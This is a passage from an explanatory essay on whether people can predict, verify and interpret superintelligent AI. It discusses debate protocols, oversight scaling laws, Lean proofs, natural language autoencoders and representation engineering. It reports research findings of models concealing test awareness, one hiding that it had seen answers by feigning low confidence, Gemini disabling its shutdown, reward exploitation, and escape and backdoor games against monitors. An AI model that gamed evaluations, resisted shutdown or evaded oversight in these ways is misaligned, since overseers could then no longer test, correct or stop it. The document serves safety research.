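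A process can also be irreducible in detail but predictable in outline. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some of these grids can't be predicted cell by cell without running every step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that correctly describe their large-scale behaviour. Similarly, an ecologist may be able to predict roughly which species will make up a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap.

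Chaos is a different obstacle to prediction, because small uncertainties grow exponentially even where the rules are simple and known. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather forecasts, which after about ten days become worse than a guess based on past records for the same place. If an error doubles every day, instruments ten times as precise extend the forecast by only 3.3 days.

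Heninger and Johnson use this to argue that a superintelligence could not always predict humans either. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable to anyone, however intelligent. A neural network is easier to predict in this respect, because a computer can usually be made to repeat a calculation exactly. But if the network interacts with people and the weather, small differences in its inputs may soon change how it acts.

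The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its detailed behaviour is not, as with climate and weather. But Heninger and Johnson warn that in some systems these statistics also change unpredictably. A system that keeps learning might be like this, in which case its past behaviour would become less and less useful for predicting its future behaviour.

### Predicting with help

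Yampolskiy's proof compares a superintelligence with a person working alone, but people studying a superintelligence would have computers, including the one it runs on. They could copy the system, put the copy in a simulated situation and see what it did. If the inputs and any random choices were the same, the copy would make the same decision as the original. The people would have predicted that decision without becoming more intelligent.

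A defender of the proof could answer that the people and the copy together are as intelligent as the superintelligence, so the rule still holds. That is true, but then in practice the rule doesn't stop people from predicting a superintelligence, as long as they can use its abilities.

The main difficulties with a copy are practical. Operators have to know the situation in advance and be able to simulate it, and each trial covers only one situation. If a copy behaves well in 1,000 randomly chosen situations, they can be 95 per cent confident only that it would misbehave in fewer than about three in every thousand similar situations. In a system that handles a hundred million requests a day, that could still mean up to 300,000 failures a day. The operators also have to recognise a harmful action when they see one. If the copy produces a plan that nobody can follow, they can predict exactly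 what the system will do but can't tell whether to allow it.

Researchers could get warning of what a system will do by reading its internal states, without having to simulate it. For example, a researcher who saw "soccer" in Claude's J-space could have predicted the model's answer without knowing anything about sport. This is like watching a chess player who writes down each move before playing it. The spectator doesn't need to be good at chess, but she has to be able to read the notation. She also gets very little warning, and none if the player doesn't write the move down. Internal states would be most useful if they revealed a system's goals, since forecasting outcomes requires knowing them.

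More time can also make up for less ability. A club player who has a day to think about each move might predict some moves that a champion finds in a minute. Vinge calls a mind weakly superhuman if it is only faster than ours, and strongly superhuman if it is better in some other way. In principle, people could catch up with a weakly superhuman mind if they had more time. To illustrate the strong kind, he asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. Like Conitzer's story about the ants, this comparison assumes a gap between us and a superintelligence that may not exist.

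A superintelligence might have more time to think than the people studying it. Vinge imagines a captive who thinks a million times faster than his guards. In one of their days, he would have the equivalent of about 2,700 years to work on a plan. Unlike the guards, people who study a computer program can stop it and examine its state for as long as they like. But a company using the system to run a factory or trade shares would be reluctant to stop it for a month every time somebody wanted to understand a decision.

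### Forecasting what a system will never do

For safety, people may not need to know what a system will do if they can be sure of some things it won't do. They can base such a forecast on what the system is able to do, regardless of what it would choose. Yudkowsky's novice knows that the chess program won't knock over the board because it has no way to do it. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument that people know the laws of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

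People can rule out an outcome only where they know all the ways it could happen. They are much less likely to know this in human psychology than in chemistry, because psychology is complicated and people have often been surprised by new ways of influencing one another. A computer's connections may give good grounds for forecasting that a system will never escape from it, but those grounds are not enough if the system can talk to its guards. Yampolskiy also quotes the argument that nobody in the tenth century could have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although their brains were much the same. We probably don't know all the relevant laws either, since no earlier generation did.

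The absence of visitors from space is weak evidence that some things are impossible even for a superintelligence. If physics allowed a far more powerful technology, such as travel faster than light, it would be even harder to explain why no other civilisation has arrived here. But this hardly helps predict whether the system can persuade a particular guard.

A weaker mind may also be able to predict a stronger one because ability is uneven. The premise overlooks this by treating intelligence as a single scale. A weak poker player may notice that a much better one touches his chips whenever he bluffs, a habit he hasn't noticed himself. She can then predict his bluffs without playing any better in other respects. Unevenness can also work against the predictor. Yampolskiy quotes a remark from Arbital that an AI system could be less capable than people overall and still surprise them, because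 it searches among options that they find hard to consider.

By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so it might be better at noticing its own habits. If the poker player learned what was giving him away, he could stop touching his chips, or start touching them when he had a good hand. If a superintelligence did the same, people could rely only on regularities that it could not change or did not know they were using.

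### Systems that know they are being tested

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI think that such a system might still be hard to predict even if people partly understood how it worked. It might consider options that no person would think of, and know things about physics or human society that nobody else did. Knowing how it made its decisions would then not be enough to predict them, as was already true of Deep Blue.

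Deep Blue's programmers did not need to predict its moves, because those moves could do no harm outside the game. If a system acted in the world, people would need to predict at least whether its actions would be harmful. Researchers who take the more worried view point out that engineers usually learn to predict a dangerous machine by testing it. This works for aircraft and rockets because they do not change their behavior to pass a test. But an AI system that had a goal its operators would not allow, and knew they were testing it, would have a reason to behave well until the tests were over.

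The possibility that a system behaves differently when observed weakens several of the replies to Yampolskiy's proof. A copy in a simulation predicts the original only if it cannot tell the simulation from reality, or would behave the same way if it could. A long record of good behaviour is poor evidence if the system has had a reason to behave well throughout. Even a forecast based on the system's goal is unreliable if people inferred that goal from the system's behaviour under observation.

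Prediction is still possible. Designers could try to make the system behave safely in a limited range of situations and then keep it within that range, so that they would not have to predict what it would do elsewhere. This is difficult because a deployed system has more influence than it had during testing and may be able to recognise the difference. Limits on what the system can physically do would hold whatever it was planning, as long as people had identified them correctly. Its internal states might also show that it had recognised a test, as the word "fake" in Claude's J-space may have done.

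## Checking a stronger system without understanding it

People who cannot predict what a superintelligence will do may still be able to check what it produces. Engineers can test a bridge design, for example, without knowing how the designer arrived at it. A weak verifier is a checker less capable than the system whose claims it checks. Several proposals for supervising advanced AI, known as scalable oversight, depend on weak verifiers being good enough.

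### Why checking can be easier than finding

A person can find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 by dividing it by one prime after another. She will succeed at the 24th prime, 89. If somebody tells her that the numbers are 89 and 97, she can check the answer with one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can do the multiplication almost instantly, but no known method would let it find the factors in a reasonable time. The checker doesn't have to trust whoever found the factors or know how they did it.

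Checking helps more with some claims than with others. One pair of factors proves that a number is not prime, and one harmful action proves that a system can do harm. But the claim that a system will never do harm covers every situation the system could be in, so no single example can prove it.

### Convincing someone who cannot see colour

A conversation can sometimes establish a claim that no single piece of evidence would. Suppose a completely colour-blind verifier holds two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. A prover tells her that they differ in colour. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she has swapped them. A prover who sees colour is right every time. One who doesn't has to guess, so his chance of being right in all of 20 rounds is

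(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576.

After 20 correct answers, the verifier has very strong evidence that the prover can tell the balls apart. She still doesn't know which one is red, and she hasn't shown that they differ in colour, since he could have relied on a faint scratch. The calculation also assumes that her coin tosses stay secret. If a mirror behind her revealed them, a colour-blind prover could pass.

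Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, and IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that such conversations can settle. The verifier may use random choices but has limited computing time, which must grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the answer is yes, an honest prover can convince her. If the answer is no, even the most powerful prover has only a small chance of convincing her that it is yes, and further rounds make that chance smaller. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length, since trying every continuation takes little memory but an enormous amount of time. Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved in 1990 that IP and PSPACE are the same class.

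In the proof, the verifier turns the question into claims about polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than ten points. So if a prover commits to a false polynomial of degree 10 and the verifier then tests it at one of a million points chosen at random, the probability that the verifier misses the error is at most 1 in 100,000.

For questions of this type, a verifier can catch a dishonest prover however much more capable the prover is. But the theorem allows the honest prover practically unlimited computing power, which no real machine has. It also requires an exactly stated question, and nobody knows how to express "Is this plan good for people?" in polynomials.

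### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed handling less exact questions by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner in training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying theoretical result that a judge with little computing power can correctly decide problems far too complex for her to solve alone, if the debaters keep breaking them down until one part is simple enough for her to judge.

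In their example, one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a step that uses a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up the version number to decide who is right.

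Debate saves effort because it follows one branch of the argument and ignores the others. If the argument is a calculation with a million steps, the opponent can point to the half that contains the error, split that half in two, and repeat until a single step is left after 20 rounds. This works only if the opponent knows which half is faulty in each round.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument too large to search. Suppose a number x is the product of two very large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. He divides all its possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this because the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. But to identify a false claim, she would have to find a factor, which would take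 far too long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it had already come up in experiments by 2020 without anyone designing it.

The proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits the question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, so he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to his error.

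Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and doesn't know which it is. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error falls to about a hundredth. She therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any dishonest prover, on average, with a limited amount of extra computation. The limit includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 128 for two subclaims but about 10.7 billion for ten, so in general Alice may use only a few per step.

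An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. These studies would lose their majority only if at least a quarter of them were worthless, so ρ is 4. If all q steps of an argument must hold, ρ equals q, because a single failure breaks the argument. Mathematical proofs are like this, and for them the protocol loses its advantage over checking every step. The protocol also rejects correct arguments that are unstable, which is safer than accepting wrong ones.

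The guarantee assumes that an honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and that the human judge is right about the last one. The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version of the paper because the definition of stability was faulty. Three of the authors later found and fixed the mistake.

### How well weaker overseers do

The first experiments on scalable oversight were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people consult an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions. People did substantially better with the assistant than without it, and better than the assistant alone.

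In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried a different approach called weak-to-strong generalization. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as training a strong model on a weaker model's answers and testing whether it outperforms the weaker model. This could work if the strong model already has the right concept and the answers only indicate which concept to use. But the strong model may instead learn to reproduce the weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. The weaker model can't distinguish between these outcomes on questions too hard for it.

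Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They measured each model's general ability by its score in a public ranking of chatbots, which uses the Elo scale from chess. They then fitted lines showing how skill on each side of a game rises with general ability, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than its overseer.

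| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the one secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The other rates are low even though the estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that worked best. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time succeeds only 59 per cent of the time. With wider gaps, the success rates generally fall further.

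The lines also show what makes oversight harder. In the main Debate experiment, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters, so using a more capable judge improved oversight. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often, but weaker models often failed to produce a backdoor that worked at all, so some of the decline in oversight reflects better programming rather than better deception.

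The models in these games are much weaker than today's best, and they cheated because the researchers told them to. Pretending to escape is also much easier than escaping. Real debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which the experiment didn't allow. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for a superintelligence. But Engels and colleagues also point out that, whatever the percentages, small risks accumulate when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each round has a 1% chance of failure and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control drops to about half after 69 rounds.

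### Proofs that nobody has followed

Checking is most reliable in mathematics, where claims are exact and a single gap invalidates a proof. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a competent person can read it and confirm that every step follows. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. The proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced in 1976 was not surveyable, because it reduced the problem to more than a thousand cases that a computer checked. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted this proof were relying on something like an experiment. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was also too long for one reader, but people had written and understood every part of it.

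Georges Gonthier answered part of this worry in 2005, when he finished a version of the proof that a computer could check from beginning to end. Programs such as Lean now check proofs in many areas of mathematics. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in an exact language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. The kernel can't discover interesting theorems or tell whether a proof is elegant, but it can check a proof from a far more capable source as reliably as one from a student.

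A successful check guarantees that the theorem, as stated in Lean, follows from the axioms if the kernel and the computer work properly, but the formal statement may not mean what its readers think it means. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers in Lean gives 0, because the natural numbers include no negatives. Someone who overlooked this could prove a different statement from the one she had in mind. A person therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

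In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing such proofs, produced by an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that most took about three hours of computing each. An expert who spent a month on each manuscript would need 60 years to finish. Many of the proofs, but not all, have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs.

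One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function used to study prime numbers all have real part 1/2. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscript contains the model's claimed proof that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

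Some of the papers are hard to read even for specialists. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". The article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker OpenAI model, called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination" when the writer asked about them. Unless somebody can point to a faulty step, such a verdict is weak evidence about whether the proof is correct. If the kernel accepts a formal version of the proof and the formal statement is right, the verdict is wrong.

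Many mathematicians object that being correct is not enough. Before the October release, more than two dozen Fields Medalists had warned in an open letter that the AI industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. After the release, Terence Tao shared a statement in which an association for human mathematics asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the association saw the publication of over 700 files at once as a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and called for a return to science centred on human understanding. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, compared the situation to that of a man who spends his life learning to survive in a rainforest, then discovers a huge resort with heated pools next door.

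OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding the main results, so even the company treats understanding them as unfinished work. Mathematicians can already use a theorem with a Lean proof without knowing which idea made it possible or whether that idea would help elsewhere. They might find out by studying the proof, since a patient reader can look up the reason for any step. But complete access to the details of a proof, like access to the weights of a neural network, does not by itself provide an explanation.

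Most questions about AI safety have no formal statement that a proof checker's kernel could check. For example, there is no exact specification of "does not try to mislead its users". We also can't infer a system's aims from a correct proof it produced.

### Models that describe other models

To check a system's aims, researchers would have to look at its internal states, and they increasingly use AI interpreters, which are AI systems that describe another AI system's internal states to people. One type, the activation verbalizer, receives activations from the model under study and answers in plain English. As Astral Codex Ten explains, researchers can train one by rewarding it for correctly reporting something they already know, such as the text the model was reading or the model's hidden instructions.

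While Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos, the model accidentally came across the answers to a test. According to a verbalizer's output, it then decided to give the correct answer with low confidence, because high confidence would "look suspicious". The model's actual answer was correct and stated with low confidence.

This kind of training works only where researchers know the right description in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns a list of activations h into a short text z. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activations from it. Training reduces the error

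|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by

1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean)

so that 0 means the text was no help and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

The formula doesn't require z to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gives a score of 0.3–0.4, which the main training raises to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the original writing style helps keep the text readable.

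Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations in several ways. In one test, Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at that point suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of Claude answered an English message in Russian. The explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found faulty examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

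The researchers also looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. In ten of 16 evaluations, the explanations showed such signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of these ten Claude never mentioned the suspicion. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. But it can miss suspicion that Claude states openly. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the explanations showed less suspicion than Claude's own words did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 positions in each long response.

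### Identifying a state without explaining it

The explanations also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text never mentioned. False claims of this kind were common and didn't become rarer with training. Anyone can check claims about the text against the text itself, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check.

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that this weakness comes from the training method. They imagine an explanation in which a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activations, so the second could be false without lowering the score. The text can therefore identify the activations without explaining them correctly.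 Šekrst and Geld add that Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text* (2026), encourages people to read more into the explanations than the tests support.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports their argument with an experiment that used one autoencoder's reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor had to choose between a correct explanation and a wrong one. When the wrong explanation came from a different conversation, it chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the wrong explanation differed from the correct one only by a single false claim, it chose correctly 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With just 35 cases, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with guessing. A human might do worse, since the reconstructor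 could compare each explanation with the activations. The autoencoder's two parts did not seem to be using a private code, because rewording an explanation made little difference. The experiment covers one autoencoder and only claims that the conversation can confirm or refute, which should be the easy ones to check.

However, interpreters do read something from the activations, despite the common objection that they merely guess what text the model is processing and rewrite it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three models, each trained to conceal a different word. All three received the same text, but the interpreter gave a different answer for each, which it could not have done from the text alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also recovered the concealed word for most of its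 test models, by describing how their activations differed from those of the original model. Its method did worse than the best existing ones at detecting models that further training had made broadly harmful.

### The regress of trust

An AI interpreter is itself a large neural network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbalizer "fundamentally a black box", because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text. If people need an interpreter to understand an opaque model, they seem to need a second one to understand that interpreter, and so on. Each additional interpreter can also introduce new mistakes.

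The regress ends if people can test an interpreter's claims without trusting any interpreter. They did this with the Russian replies by finding the faulty training examples. They can also secretly plant a concept in a model and ask the interpreter what it finds, much as the colour-blind verifier tests the prover. If the researcher picks one of ten concepts at random each time, an interpreter that can't read the activations has a one in a million chance of being right six times in a row. Six correct answers would show that the interpreter can recognise planted concepts, but not that it reports everything else, such as a plan that developed during training.

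Šekrst and Geld point out that independent tests are missing where people most need them. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. AI agents equipped with an autoencoder could find the cause of this behaviour without seeing the model's training data. The researchers could confirm the agents' answer because they already knew the cause. For a model in ordinary use, nobody would have a known answer to check the agents' answer against.

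The verbalizer is also usually a copy of the model it describes, so if that model had a reason to hide something, the copy might have the same reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that the verbalizer will learn to report honestly even if the original model would not, because training rewards it for describing the activations fully. This seems plausible for anything that makes up a large part of the activations, but, as with sparse autoencoders, leaving out something small and dangerous would hardly change the score. Researchers could use a different model as the verbalizer, but it would probably understand the original model less well, according to Astral Codex Ten. Some information, such as the secret phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour, might also be impossible for any verbalizer to put into words.

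### What people learn from an interpreter

If an interpreter reports that a model suspects it is being tested, and a reader believes this only because the interpreter is usually right, she is trusting the report without understanding why the model is suspicious. She still wouldn't understand why if the interpreter were always right.

The researchers who traced the Russian replies to faulty training data learned much more. They could explain why the model switched languages and knew which examples to correct. The interpreter had suggested where to look, but they understood the cause because they had checked it themselves. But their understanding was narrow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what a model represents at one point, not the procedure it follows. The method would not have found the trigonometry in the adding network unless the network could have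 put it into words.

People could understand a superintelligence in the same piecemeal way, by using an interpreter to generate possible explanations and testing the important ones. How much they understood would depend on how many explanations they had time to test. An autoencoder produces up to 500 tokens (word fragments) of text about a single activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to run one on every position of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. People would therefore have to choose which activations to examine, and a system that could predict their choices might be able to keep its plans out of those activations.

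## What interpretability research can aim for

People who can examine only some of a system's activations have to decide which questions they most need to answer. So far as the premises of the argument about superintelligence hold, no single person could understand the whole system, a group of specialists would not automatically understand it, and unaided people could not foresee its every decision. This leaves many narrower questions open to study. For example, checking whether one particular answer is honest requires neither a complete account of the system nor a forecast of everything it will do.

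| Question | What people would have to do | Premise that threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer honest? | Recognise one internal state, without explaining it | None directly |
| Does the system have a hidden goal? | Explain what its choices in many situations have in common | Composition, if the goal depends on many parts |
| Will it ever do X? | Verify a claim about every situation, or make X impossible | Prediction |
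| How does it do Y? | Follow a mechanism step by step | The limits of a single mind, and composition if several people share the work |
| Do we understand all of it? | All of these, for everything the system does | All of them |

The question about honesty may still be hard to answer, since dishonesty need not correspond to any simple pattern in a network. The question about hidden goals has a further difficulty, because a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception while people examine it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older critique of the field, quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger on this point. Just as a cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, yet do so when the chance comes. Researchers would then find no plan in its activations, and would have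 to predict what the model would do in a situation it had never faced.

### A brain scan for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very probably reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, along with the flaws in its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct the problems they found and scan it again. Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

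Interpretability research can aim for a scan that reveals problems in a model without explaining the whole system. A full catalogue of the model's concepts would be enormous. Amodei says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model of its time, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Labelling all of them would still not show whether the model was dangerous. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* points out that a feature for guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun.

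Amodei's main worry is that the scan will not be ready in time. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. But he also thinks interpretability is not "an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance helps people diagnose some problems.

### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest in AI Frontiers that the comparison with MRI supports their own top-down approach. A brain scan shows blood flow and the areas associated with certain tasks, but nobody can use it to trace a thought from neuron to neuron. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study AI models in the same way.

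Their preferred method, representation engineering, looks for patterns across many neurons. In a common version, researchers collect pairs of contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same questions, and record the activations h in one layer. They then compute

v = (average of h for honest answers) − (average of h for dishonest answers)

The list v is a direction in the activations. To read a new activation, researchers multiply its numbers by those in v and add up the products. To steer the model, they add a multiple of v while it is running:

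h′ = h + αv

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activations of (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 1) for dishonest ones. The difference, v, is (2, 0). Scoring activations by their dot product with v gives 6 for the honest average and 2 for the dishonest one. A new answer with activations (2.8, 4) scores 5.6, which is close to the honest average's score. Adding v to the dishonest average gives (3, 1), the honest average, and none of these calculations requires knowing what either neuron does.

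Hendrycks and Hiscott report that they have used representation engineering to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, to remove knowledge with dangerous uses, and to edit models' values. These results are useful but mostly about control.

The method depends heavily on the examples. If the dishonest answers are also shorter or more hesitant, v will partly measure length or hesitation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested deception probes, which are simple formulas fitted to activations in a similar way. Training a harmless model in odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, was enough to cause false alarms.

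Steering can mislead researchers too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for hidden behaviour in language models. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only talk to the models, but in only 22.3 per cent when it could also compare their normal answers with answers steered towards honesty. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing these false leads.

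The top-down approach avoids the argument from bounded minds for some questions but not for others. If honesty has a reliable score, anyone can understand that score without combining accounts of the system's parts, just as one can read a thermometer without tracking molecules. But the score doesn't show how the system decides to mislead somebody, so for questions about mechanisms the approach only sets an easier goal.

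It also requires researchers to have the concept already, because they can't collect contrasting examples of an alien concept or of a form of deception that nobody has thought of. And they can test an honesty score only on answers whose honesty they can judge in some other way, which might not include a superintelligence's most important answers.

### Google DeepMind's change of plan

In late 2025, the interpretability team that Neel Nanda leads at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for choosing research by its likely contribution to safety and testing it on concrete tasks.

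The team's own account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, calls these proxy tasks, meaning tasks that give a clear result on a current model and stand in for a problem researchers expect with later ones. The team says it learned little from months of reducing the errors of sparse autoencoders, because nobody knew how small the errors needed to be. Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly on a test in which the model writes "I should lie now" and still miss a model that lies without writing that it will.

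The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in this model because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations corresponding to this awareness and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. The researchers did not need to know how the model distinguished tests from ordinary use. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering, despite all the work that had gone into them.

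Another possible explanation is that the direction might have included something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it produced misconduct the model would never have shown by itself. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. Either way, the original score of zero was not good evidence that the model was safe, and researchers learned this partly by looking inside it.

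In another case, the team read a model's written reasoning instead of looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that would shut the model down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown, even when asked to allow it. The team found confusion in the reasoning about which instruction mattered more. When they stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This explanation is tiny compared with the model, but it led to a testable prediction. It may not apply elsewhere, since another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

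The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up, and concedes that technically it is, at least on complete reverse-engineering. It thinks networks have some legible structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which researchers have made little progress. It is willing to ignore that tail or to put bounds on its effects. Bounding the harm the tail could do would answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about edge cases, whereas ignoring it would leave out the cases they are worried about.

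A commenter on the announcement objected that planning for useful results steers people away from fundamental discoveries, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. Nobody knows the right balance, and it depends on how much time is left, because a discovery that takes twenty years can't help someone who has to approve a model next spring.

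### Looking for a planted goal

Researchers can measure how much auditors find out with an auditing game, in which a red team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit and a blue team tries to discover what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four blue teams auditing the model found the hidden objective. Amodei, apparently describing the same exercise, says that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. The DeepMind team admires the study but cautions that the auditors had a collection of documents that included a few obviously suspicious ones from the model's training, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. Auditors of a real system might have no such documents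 to find.

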